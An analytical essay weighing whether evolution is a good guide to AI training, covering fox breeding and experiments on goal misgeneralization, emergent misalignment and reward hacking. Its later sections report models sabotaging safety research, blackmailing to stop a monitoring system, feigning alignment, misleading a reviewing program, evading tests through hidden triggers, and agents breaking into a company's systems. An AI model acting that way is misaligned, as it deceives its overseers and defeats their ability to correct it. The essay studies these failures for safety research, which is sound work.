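In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that developers will try to make AI systems that behave well in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas evolution wasn't trying to make creatures that would still maximise their fitness in them. Developers can watch a system in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and can use interpretability tools, which show part of what happens inside a network. They can also train a system away from seeking power or copying itself, both of which natural selection strongly favoured.

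One defender of the book replied that its comparison with evolution covers only the link between a single training run and the preferences it produces, and that the book argues separately that developers won't manage to find and correct the mistakes. That may be a fair reading, but human evolution would then show only that an uncorrected process is hard to predict, and the argument for disaster would depend mostly on whether corrections fail.

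### Breeding as the closer comparison

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because breeders shape their animals on purpose. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would probably turn out that way, at least across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until their abilities were far beyond those of humans today.

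The best evidence about breeding for temperament comes from an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959 to breed tame silver foxes from fur-farm stock. Lyudmila Trut ran it with him and continued it after his death. Starting when each pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food and tried to stroke it. The team bred only the tamest foxes, about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females. They didn't train the foxes, so that any lasting change would come from breeding. Trut reported in 1999 that the tamest class, whose members whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation, 35 per cent of the twentieth, and at least 70 per cent of the foxes at the time she wrote.

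A standard formula shows why this happened so quickly. Each generation, the average of a trait changes by its heritability multiplied by how far the chosen parents exceed the average. The top 5 per cent of a bell curve average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20 per cent average 1.40, so the fox parents averaged about 1.73, the midpoint of the two. Trut put heritability at about 35 per cent. The average should therefore have risen by 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or 6 in ten generations if the variation lasted.

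In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that pups from the tame line could also use a person's gestures to find hidden food, a skill nobody had selected for. They did this as well as dog puppies and better than ordinary farm foxes. So selecting for one friendly trait can bring other useful traits with it. But the breeding experiment is less striking than popular accounts suggest. The foxes weren't wild at the start, because Canadian fur farmers had already bred their ancestors for decades. And when the same institute bred a separate line for aggression, it got foxes that attack people, so breeding is just as good at producing a bad temperament.

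Dogs have changed more than the foxes. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The breeds that do are mostly ones that people bred for aggression. It is less clear how much of this change people chose deliberately, because wolves that tolerated people may have begun taming themselves by scavenging near camps, long before anyone decided which ones should breed.

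All this is encouraging about temperament, but obedient dogs can have different motives. About a quarter of Labradors carry a gene deletion associated with a larger appetite. In 2016 Eleanor Raffan and colleagues found it in about three-quarters of a group of 81 assistance dogs, probably because trainers often reward dogs with food and hungry dogs therefore do better in training. People who wanted good helpers seem to have selected partly for a strong desire for food. This does little harm, because the worst a Labrador can do to satisfy its appetite is steal food.

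A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking for himself, makes a similar point using tigers as an example. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing selected against the colour. He expects developers to shape only the traits of AI systems that they know to check, and thinks nobody knows what the others are. He adds that even dog breeders, who start with an animal whose main traits they already understand, couldn't breed pugs and bulldogs without breathing problems.

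Developers can specify much more than breeders can. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English, but a language model learns it from billions of examples that people can read.

Breeding gives us no information about what a good-tempered animal would do if it became enormously capable. Suppose someone bred dogs until they were far cleverer than people. The dogs might still love having owners, but they could design owners who never went to work or tired of throwing sticks, and then they might have little use for us. This example comes from a supporter of the breeding comparison, who adds that the breeders would have many generations to notice and correct the problem.

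### Concepts that exist before the reward

Desires evolved long before concepts. Animals were hungry for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had a concept of nutrition, and no ancestral human had a concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a desire.

Evolution shaped human motives before anyone had a concept of genetic fitness. Language models learn in the opposite order. By the end of pretraining, a model can define genetic fitness and explain what a promise is, why people resent broken promises and what excuses people make for breaking them. Reinforcement learning can then connect the model's behaviour to human values that it already represents.

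There is some technical reason to expect this to work. If a network already computes whether a statement is deceptive, gradient descent can make the network's answers depend on the result with only a small change, while building a new deception detector would probably take many steps. But the same reasoning applies to every concept the network has, including what people like to hear.

Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that human text passes on human values and ways of thinking, and that chatbots' failures so far haven't been very alien. Some chatbots flatter users to the point of dependency, for the ordinary commercial reason that flattery keeps people coming back. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, became jealous and angry after it failed to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier points out that such open hostility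 has since become extremely rare, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote. These failures are good evidence that models pick up human patterns, but those patterns include some, such as jealousy, that nobody would want in a powerful system.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that representing a value is different from holding it. On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that you don't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. They compare a language model to someone shut in a box for trillions of hours, learning to predict a conversation between two alien creatures. That person could come to understand the creatures without sharing any of their desires.

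They are right about prediction by itself, since a pretrained model can continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letter but can't hold the values of both. But developers then reward some of these patterns and discourage others, which the prisoner's captors never do. If a user writes that the neighbours are sending him messages through the television, a suitably trained model can recognise the delusion and question it gently. Some chatbots have instead encouraged beliefs like this, because their training also rewarded pleasing the user. Both kinds of model may have the same concept of a delusion but have learned to use it differently. Having such concepts available makes good goals easier for training to reach than genetic fitness ever was for selection, but it doesn't make them the likely result of a careless reward.

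### Choosing a signal and getting a goal

Developers choose the reward, but they can't directly choose what a system comes to want because of it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, or like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks from its owner. Any of these motives would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour if the AI could make its own bright lights or its own smiling owner.

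The most important advantage of choosing the environment is that developers can distinguish between goals that normally lead to the same behaviour. Selection couldn't separate a taste for sweetness from a desire for calories, but a designer who suspected the problem could have put sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories, on the savannah and rewarded the people who left it alone. In the barn example, the owner could frown while the AI paints and see whether it stops. This works only for alternatives that someone thinks of, and only if the system can't tell that it is being tested and act accordingly.

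*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues on its companion site against trying to recreate the conditions that made people kind by training AI systems to live in simulated tribes. Biologists can only partly explain how kindness evolved, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect those explanations to be missing at least one vital cause. They doubt that evolution would produce human values again even if it restarted from something like a jellyfish, and they think gradient descent would be even less likely to do so. This is a good objection to relying on copying those conditions, but a developer doesn't need to reproduce all of human psychology to train a system to be honest.

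The reward can also measure the wrong thing. Poultry breeders discovered that picking the individual hens that lay the most eggs in a shared cage can mean picking bullies that do well by injuring the others. The geneticist William Muir instead selected hens by the output of the whole cage. He reported in 1996 that yearly deaths had fallen from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent in two generations, while eggs per hen had risen from 91 to 237. This problem was quick to fix because deaths are easy to count. It is much harder to notice that rewarding an AI for convincing answers has taught it to deceive.

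Researchers disagree about how often training will produce a wrong goal. One common argument is that a vast number of minds would pass any set of tests, and that very few of them would want what the developers want. MacAskill answers that most directions in which you could fire a gun miss the target, but that this doesn't show how often you will hit it if you aim. There is also good evidence that neural networks favour simple patterns, so it matters less that an enormous number of complicated ones also fit the data.

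In *The Standard Analogy*, a written dialogue about AI risk, an optimistic character says that people can use a general method and still know what it does. Chess programmers use a search through possible moves to find good tactics instead of copying how grandmasters think. AI developers likewise specify the training data and use a general method to fit it.

The simplest pattern for a network to learn may not be the one its developers had in mind. Image classifiers, for example, partly rely on real regularities in photographs that people don't notice. It therefore matters whether developers can choose data that fit the intended goal better than any equally simple alternative. For now, they can at least read samples of the data and get some idea of what a model will learn from it. They will lose much of that check if AI systems write most of the training data for other AI systems faster than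 people can read it.

### Situations that tests can't reach

A model that failed 0.3 per cent of the time would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 varied tests without a failure. If a model does pass them all, its developers can be fairly confident that it fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time in similar situations, but they have learned much less about situations unlike the tests.

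Retraining after a failure helps less than one might expect if most training runs go wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of runs produce a model with a bad goal, and the tests catch 90 per cent of the bad models and pass every good one. Out of 100 runs, 9 bad models and 10 good ones pass, so a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will release a bad one 47 per cent of the time. If only 10 per cent of runs went wrong, the figure would be about 1 per cent. A developer who trains directly on the failed tests may do worse, because the model can learn to pass those tests without acquiring a better goal.

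Designers may be unable to stage some of the most important situations in a test. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares argues that a very capable AI would have options that no test could convincingly offer it. Telling a man that he is emperor of the galaxy wouldn't reveal how he would behave as emperor, because he wouldn't believe it. Giving an AI power gradually might not work either, since a disloyal one would have reason to behave well until it had more.

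Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the outlook would be different if every problem appeared early and had an easy solution. They would then claim only that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies". But they expect some problems to appear only after an AI has reflected for a long time, corrected its own thinking or built other AI systems.

MacAskill took up this disagreement in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bensinger's side holds that present alignment work is insufficient, a weaker claim than that it is irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident even of that. Researchers may get help from AI systems of roughly human ability, and may gain time by restricting those systems or making deals with them. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high, perhaps between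 1 and 40 per cent, but not close to certain. Collier also thinks that near-certainty requires a radical break between present systems and superhuman ones.

MacAskill and Collier's case against near-certainty is stronger. The emperor example shows that tests leave some situations untested, but it doesn't show what a system will do in those situations. A general who has served loyally for twenty years might be loyal or might be waiting until he has an army.

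The larger weakness in the optimists' case is that designers who have a control may not use it well. A careful company would test a finished system in strange situations that played no part in its training, and start over if the system failed. Starting over could take months of work while competitors moved ahead. Training the system to pass the failed test might take days, but the company would then have little idea why the system passed.

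### Selecting for intelligence

Developers can also aim at intelligence itself. Natural selection favoured intelligence only when it led to more surviving offspring, and for most animals a larger brain isn't worth the extra food. Christiano has argued that selection hardly favoured general intelligence until recently in our own lineage, and that progress was continuous once selection began to favour it.

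We can use the formula for the foxes to estimate how much this matters. Suppose the number of surviving children has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4, and its correlation with intelligence is 0.05. If we count each parent once per child, parents exceed the average intelligence by 0.05 × 1.4/2, or 0.035 standard deviations. Breeders who selected for intelligence as strictly as Belyaev and Trut selected their foxes would achieve 1.73, about fifty times as much. That number doesn't apply to gradient descent, which doesn't work by choosing parents, but aiming at a trait is clearly much faster than waiting for it to lead to more offspring. This speedup is in addition to the one from avoiding evolution's waste.

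However, developers have to build much of what already existed in nature. Animals had a complete world to learn in, and no one had to score their lives. The challenges also became harder automatically, since foxes had to get faster as hares did. Programs that learn Go by playing themselves also face an opponent that improves as they do, but there is no equally simple way to learn to run a hospital. Developers would need realistic simulated patients, staff and budgets, and some way to tell good management from a trick that improves the figures.

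Turning human text into a training environment took almost no work, but building realistic tasks takes more. If an engineer needs two days to build and check each task, 100,000 tasks will take about 870 years of work. AI systems can write many of them, but someone still has to check that the tasks require the intended skill.

Designers also have to supply the model's basic design. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that natural selection could try entirely different ways of constructing an organism, while gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a fixed design. If that design can't support human-level intelligence, people or their AI systems will have to find a better one.

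### Verdicts

Designers' control moderately strengthens the timelines argument. Designers can optimize directly for intelligence, which natural selection never did, and this should speed up progress most in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where realistic tasks and reliable scores are easy to produce. The advantage is much smaller for work that takes years to judge or depends on many other people. The difficulty of building training environments for such work could delay human-level AI even if gradient descent is an excellent way to learn from them.

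The misalignment argument is considerably weaker for goals that developers can anticipate, because they can create situations in which a good goal and a bad one lead to different behaviour. Foxes and dogs are also evidence that deliberate selection can produce a friendly temperament, which counts against the argument's conclusion as well as weakening the support for it. The argument remains serious for goals that nobody thinks to check and for choices that a system will face only once it is very capable. Its force also depends on how patient developers are, and evolution provides no evidence about that.

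## What experiments on trained models show

Researchers can't rerun human evolution, but they can train a model, change its circumstances and watch what it does. If the misalignment argument is right about gradient descent, a model trained only in situations where the intended goal and some other goal lead to the same behaviour will often pursue the other goal in new circumstances, in ways its developers didn't foresee. Critics such as Pope and Collier expect behaviour to stay recognisably close to what training rewarded, and most failures to come from bad rewards or bad data. Both sides allow for some bad behaviour, so a single example is weak evidence for either. Researchers can learn more by measuring how far bad behaviour spreads beyond the training task, and by testing whether controls that evolution lacked can stop it.

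The misalignment argument is about lasting unwanted goals, which would lead a system to seek the same outcome in many situations and to work around obstacles. Few experiments test for such goals directly. A model can misbehave without having them. For example, a model that gives a patient dangerous advice may simply be wrong about medicine, and one that rigs a test may do nothing similar when there is no score to gain.

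### Running past the coin

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a small network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the character still cleared the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Running right and fetching the coin had always earned the same reward in training, just as sweetness and calories went together for our ancestors.

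Gradient descent's precise credit assignment didn't prevent this, because running right and going for the coin earned the same reward. But the researchers controlled the environment, and when they put the coin somewhere else in a few per cent of the training levels, the mistake became much rarer. The experiment shows how an ambiguity in training can cause a failure later, and how easily a designer who has noticed the ambiguity can remove it, though it is a stretch to say that a network this simple *wants* to run right.

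### Insecure code and villains

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no warning to the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, and about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or malicious. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

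Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code didn't cause it, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So the apparent reason for writing the code seemed to matter as well as the code itself.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, reports the same effect in models trained to give bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance. When a user asked a model trained only on bad car advice how to make money quickly, it proposed robbing a bank. The researchers also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so the training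 probably strengthened a malicious character that the model had already learned to imitate, rather than building one piece by piece.

Wang and colleagues looked for this character using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The strongest responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the malice in models trained on bad data. Some of the misaligned reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their working.

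Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the text most connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

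This fits neither side's expectations well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect alien preferences, like Mink's taste for gibberish, but these models behaved like stereotypical villains, which supports Collier's view that chatbots fail in human ways. But the bad behaviour spread much further than Pope's account of human learning would suggest, since a mechanic whose boss pays him to give bad advice about brakes doesn't usually come to favour exterminating humanity.

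In these experiments, learning from human text made a bad concept easy for later training to reach. Such learning is one of the main differences between AI training and evolution, and people usually hope it will make good concepts easy to reach. The developers' control over the data didn't help either, but only because the researchers had deliberately chosen bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, broad misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad. When they used text with ordinary human errors, such as wrong solutions to maths problems, fewer than 1 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned as long as the models remained coherent.

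The effect also varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on questions outside the training subject. They divided each change by the largest increase possible from the model's starting rate. If a model's rate of deception rises from 20 to 60 per cent, for example, the change is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

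Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the change, rather than fine-tuning in general. The change had no clear relationship with model size. The two newest models changed least, which would be encouraging if we knew why. But the fine-tuning method left parts of 48 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers untouched, so it may have had little effect on that model. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its answers that seem malicious may just be mistakes. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

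The eight models trained on insecure code, the data that first raised this concern, gave almost no misaligned answers to Betley's eight original questions. The training did make them more discriminatory, which those questions weren't designed to detect. A single rate of misaligned answers can therefore overstate or understate the problem.

The variation is partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to predict, with some success, which questions it would answer badly afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but had little success in finding one that taught the model the narrow task equally well and left it better behaved elsewhere. What a model learned before fine-tuning seems to determine much of how it generalises afterwards.

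### From cheating to sabotage

No developer would deliberately train a product to write insecure code, but reinforcement learning rewards cheating whenever a test fails to catch it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning where such cheating was possible.

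As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave more in other ways. It reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12 per cent of the time. Further safety training on chat-style questions made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

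Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently found the same pattern with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems, with the tests made wrong so that an honest solution would fail, and included hints about how to cheat in the prompt. They then put the trained model in invented situations. In one, it learned that a new monitoring system would detect any misalignment, and it had information it could use for blackmail to prevent the installation. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in such situations, while models that never discovered cheating during training showed no such change.

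Wang and colleagues had seen a milder effect. After learning to cheat on coding problems, their models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

These experiments are better evidence for the misalignment argument than the insecure code experiments are. The developers wanted working programs and rewarded passing tests, which usually go together, but the models also learned something else. Precise credit assignment strengthened the cheating because cheating earned the reward. The developers' control over the reward would have helped if they had used it to fix the tests. When Jose and Stastny did fix them, the problem didn't arise.

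It is harder to say whether these models had acquired a lasting unwanted goal. Blackmail to avoid monitoring is consistent with one, since a model with secret aims would want to avoid detection, but a model playing a villain would do the same, and the scenario made blackmail an obvious option. To be confident that a model had such a goal, we would need to see it pursue the same end across unrelated tasks whose prompts didn't suggest it.

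### Permission to cheat

One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting. Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but on their other evaluations it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, inoculation prompting prevented the wider misbehaviour most reliably, and Anthropic has used it in training its own models.

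A developer can change what a model learns from a reward by changing what the reward appears to mean. Natural selection has no equivalent, because extra offspring spread a gene in the same way whatever the reason for them. This is a real advantage for developers, but it has been unreliable so far. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

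Since a prompt has to be present during training, Jose and Stastny tested whether changing the model's beliefs beforehand would give the same protection. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents, including a story about how the search for exploits had become a foundation of trustworthy AI. The model accepted the idea, defending cheating in debates and judging its own cheating more favourably.

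Then they trained the model on the faulty tests, and it became more misaligned than models that had not been given the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the chance of that group getting the four highest scores would be 1 in 126. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad character instead of replacing it. They succeeded in using documents to create a new association, between cheating and certain ethical views.

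This is worrying for anyone who hopes to judge a model by its stated views. The model described cheating the way its developers intended across a wide range of questions, but its answers didn't indicate how further training would change it.

### Faults that pass the usual tests

Emergent misalignment seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code, and afterwards 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

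Quick recoveries can be misleading, though. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also appeared to undo the damage almost at once, but differences in answer length in the training data explained most of this. With those differences removed, models went back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the data changed. The experiments also found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment, which makes the persona explanation less secure than it looks from OpenAI's work alone.

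Ordinary tests can also miss an incomplete recovery. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. They asked the usual open questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to fill in a Python code template. The template was unrelated to the questions but resembled the insecure training examples.

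| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, code template | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, code template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The percentages are the shares of misaligned answers. A developer who asked only the plain questions would conclude that the good conversations had fixed the problem, even when those conversations made up just a tenth of the data. Training on the insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good conversations had a similar result.

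The cue can be unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20 per cent of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip.

Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Prompts that resembled the inoculating instruction could bring the misbehaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. The misbehaviour was less common, but didn't disappear, when models trained on their own answers or when the training examples included reasoning. Both conditions are closer to real reinforcement learning.

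Retraining, an option evolution lacked, reduced the failure without removing it and made what was left harder to find. These faults are still easier to look for than the ones that worry Yudkowsky and Soares most, which a developer would have to test for by convincing the model that it held vast power. The triggers in these experiments resembled the training data, so a developer who knows that the data included insecure code can test the model with code templates.

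### Stories about well-behaved AI

Developers train language models on a great deal of text about AI before training them to be assistants, and much of that text describes machines that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text affects how models behave. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face serious choices and behave either badly or well.

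They then gave the models more than 4,000 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The rest came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
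|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples to the training data worked much better than removing bad ones. In many of the good stories, the AI considers the harmful action and explains why it won't take it, and that reasoning is missing from training data with no text about AI. The benefit lasted through fine-tuning on conversations and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The stories lowered scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when in training they were added.

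The 9 per cent in the table's middle column is less impressive than it looks, because the model had read thousands of documents about situations like each of those scenarios. The textbook result is better evidence. Choosing at random would select the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent doesn't show that training on web text had inclined it to seek power. Picking one of two answers is also much easier than behaving well throughout a long task, which models of this size can't do.

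Here the developers' control of the text clearly changed the models' behaviour in the direction they wanted. But when Tice and colleagues tested for emergent misalignment, the training didn't protect the models against it. They also didn't try the kind of reinforcement learning that teaches models to cheat. Jose and Stastny also cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of similar training often disappeared after further training and didn't carry over to more realistic tests. Training on good stories seems to give a model a better starting point that later rewards can still spoil.

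### Repairs by automated researchers

The most favourable evidence for designers' control comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, to look for better training methods. The agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking, in small open models with between about 2 and 7 billion parameters. Each attempt followed the same steps:

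1. An agent reads earlier results and proposes a method.
2. A monitor checks that the method doesn't use test data or copy a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program scores it on three to five safety tests and rejects it if its general ability has clearly fallen.
5. The agents share the result and try again, for up to 48 hours.

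The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that made large gains on two tests and none on a third would score zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one test. Agents that worked on a single test did find methods that didn't carry over to others.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also helped on a safety test the agents had not seen, and the methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations of at most five turns, designed to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better on almost every failure. But in two runs on flattery, the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

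Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to the one that matters in the long run, where a weaker AI helps align a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for Anthropic's released model. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it was correcting, so this doesn't show that the method would work across a large gap in capability.

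Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined cheat might have succeeded.

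The designers had every advantage in these experiments. They knew what the failure was, had several independent ways to measure it and could retrain as often as they liked. Under those conditions the critics' optimism looks justified. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve if nobody has built a test for a failure, and that some failures may be too rare or too mild in today's models for anyone to have tried to build one. They add that other failures may appear only after days of work, which would make each attempt at a repair slow. They also didn't check whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

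### Two incidents in 2026

Problems have also appeared in more capable systems than most of these experiments used. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation the month before. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. That sounds more like an attempt to cheat on the evaluation than a sign of a lasting hostile goal.

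Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Training on human text, precise credit assignment and the developer's freedom to choose rewards hadn't prevented the problem, but testing before release let the company hold the model back. We can't tell from either incident whether the models had goals that outlasted the task, or what those goals were.

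### Whether direct evidence makes evolution irrelevant

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that even poor evidence about trained models is better than a comparison with evolution, and gives an example from its author's experience. In 2015 it seemed obvious that any intelligent AI would have visible goals, because intelligent animals do, but chatbots turned out to hold intelligent conversations with hardly any goal-directed behaviour. The example is weaker now that developers train models to work as agents for hours at a time, but it is still a good reason to be careful about reasoning from animals to AI.

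The essay is right about present models. The example of sucralose isn't needed to show that gradient descent can produce behaviour developers didn't intend, because a model trained on car advice has recommended bank robbery. Experiments can also show under what conditions the failure happens, which human evolution can't, because researchers can change one part of the training at a time. They have found that repairing faulty tests prevents misbehaviour from spreading, that giving the model permission to cheat often prevents it too, and that changing the model's professed beliefs may not.

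The misalignment argument doesn't depend on evolution either. A commenter on the essay makes the case that if you optimise a very large system until it scores well, you can't tell from the score how the system achieves it, so you can't say much about how it will behave in new conditions until you study it. This version is hard to dispute, but it supports uncertainty and further study rather than a prediction of near-certain disaster.

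A serious objection is that we can't infer the behaviour of far more capable models from today's models. Most of the models in these experiments couldn't have carried out a plan against their developers, and Tice and colleagues say theirs were too weak for some of the more advanced kinds of misbehaviour. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. And researchers deliberately produced many of the failures described here, so we can't tell from these experiments how often such failures would arise in careful commercial training.

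All of this limits what the experiments can tell us, but it doesn't make evolution a better guide. Humans' options grew enormously after their basic desires had formed, and the experiments don't test how models behave after a change like that. But the human case is only one case, it involves a different kind of learning, and nobody corrected the results along the way.

Direct evidence can also improve with each new generation of models, because researchers can repeat the same tests and see whether failures become rarer or only harder to detect. Domingues and colleagues found no clear trend with size, but their models ranged only from 4 to 70 billion parameters, and all were far from superhuman. Experiments have already replaced evolution as evidence on whether training can go wrong, and partly on whether people can correct the problem when it does. They haven't yet shown whether a system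 that behaves well under supervision would still behave well once it no longer needed its supervisors, and evolution adds only a weak reason for concern about that.

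## Weighing the differences for both conclusions at once

Most of the differences between natural selection and gradient descent make it more likely that human-level AI will come soon, and most also weaken the argument that it will be misaligned. People worry most about AI that arrives soon and has the wrong goals. The probability of both happening depends on how likely each one is and on how the two are connected. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how this works, and readers can substitute their own.

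### Two conclusions from one premise

Let E be the claim that evolution is a good guide to AI training. Someone gives short timelines a probability of 0.7 if E is true and 0.4 if it is false. They give misalignment 0.6 if E is true and 0.2 if it is false. Suppose also that once they know whether E is true, learning about one conclusion would tell them nothing more about the other. The chance of both is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 if E is true and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 if it is false. With 50 per cent credence in E, they get:

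- Short timelines: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55
- Misalignment: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40
- Both together: 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.25

Multiplying 0.55 by 0.40 gives 0.22, which is too low because the two beliefs are correlated. If this person learned that human-level AI would arrive soon, their credence in E would rise from 50 to 64 per cent, which would in turn raise their probability for misalignment from 40 to 45 per cent.

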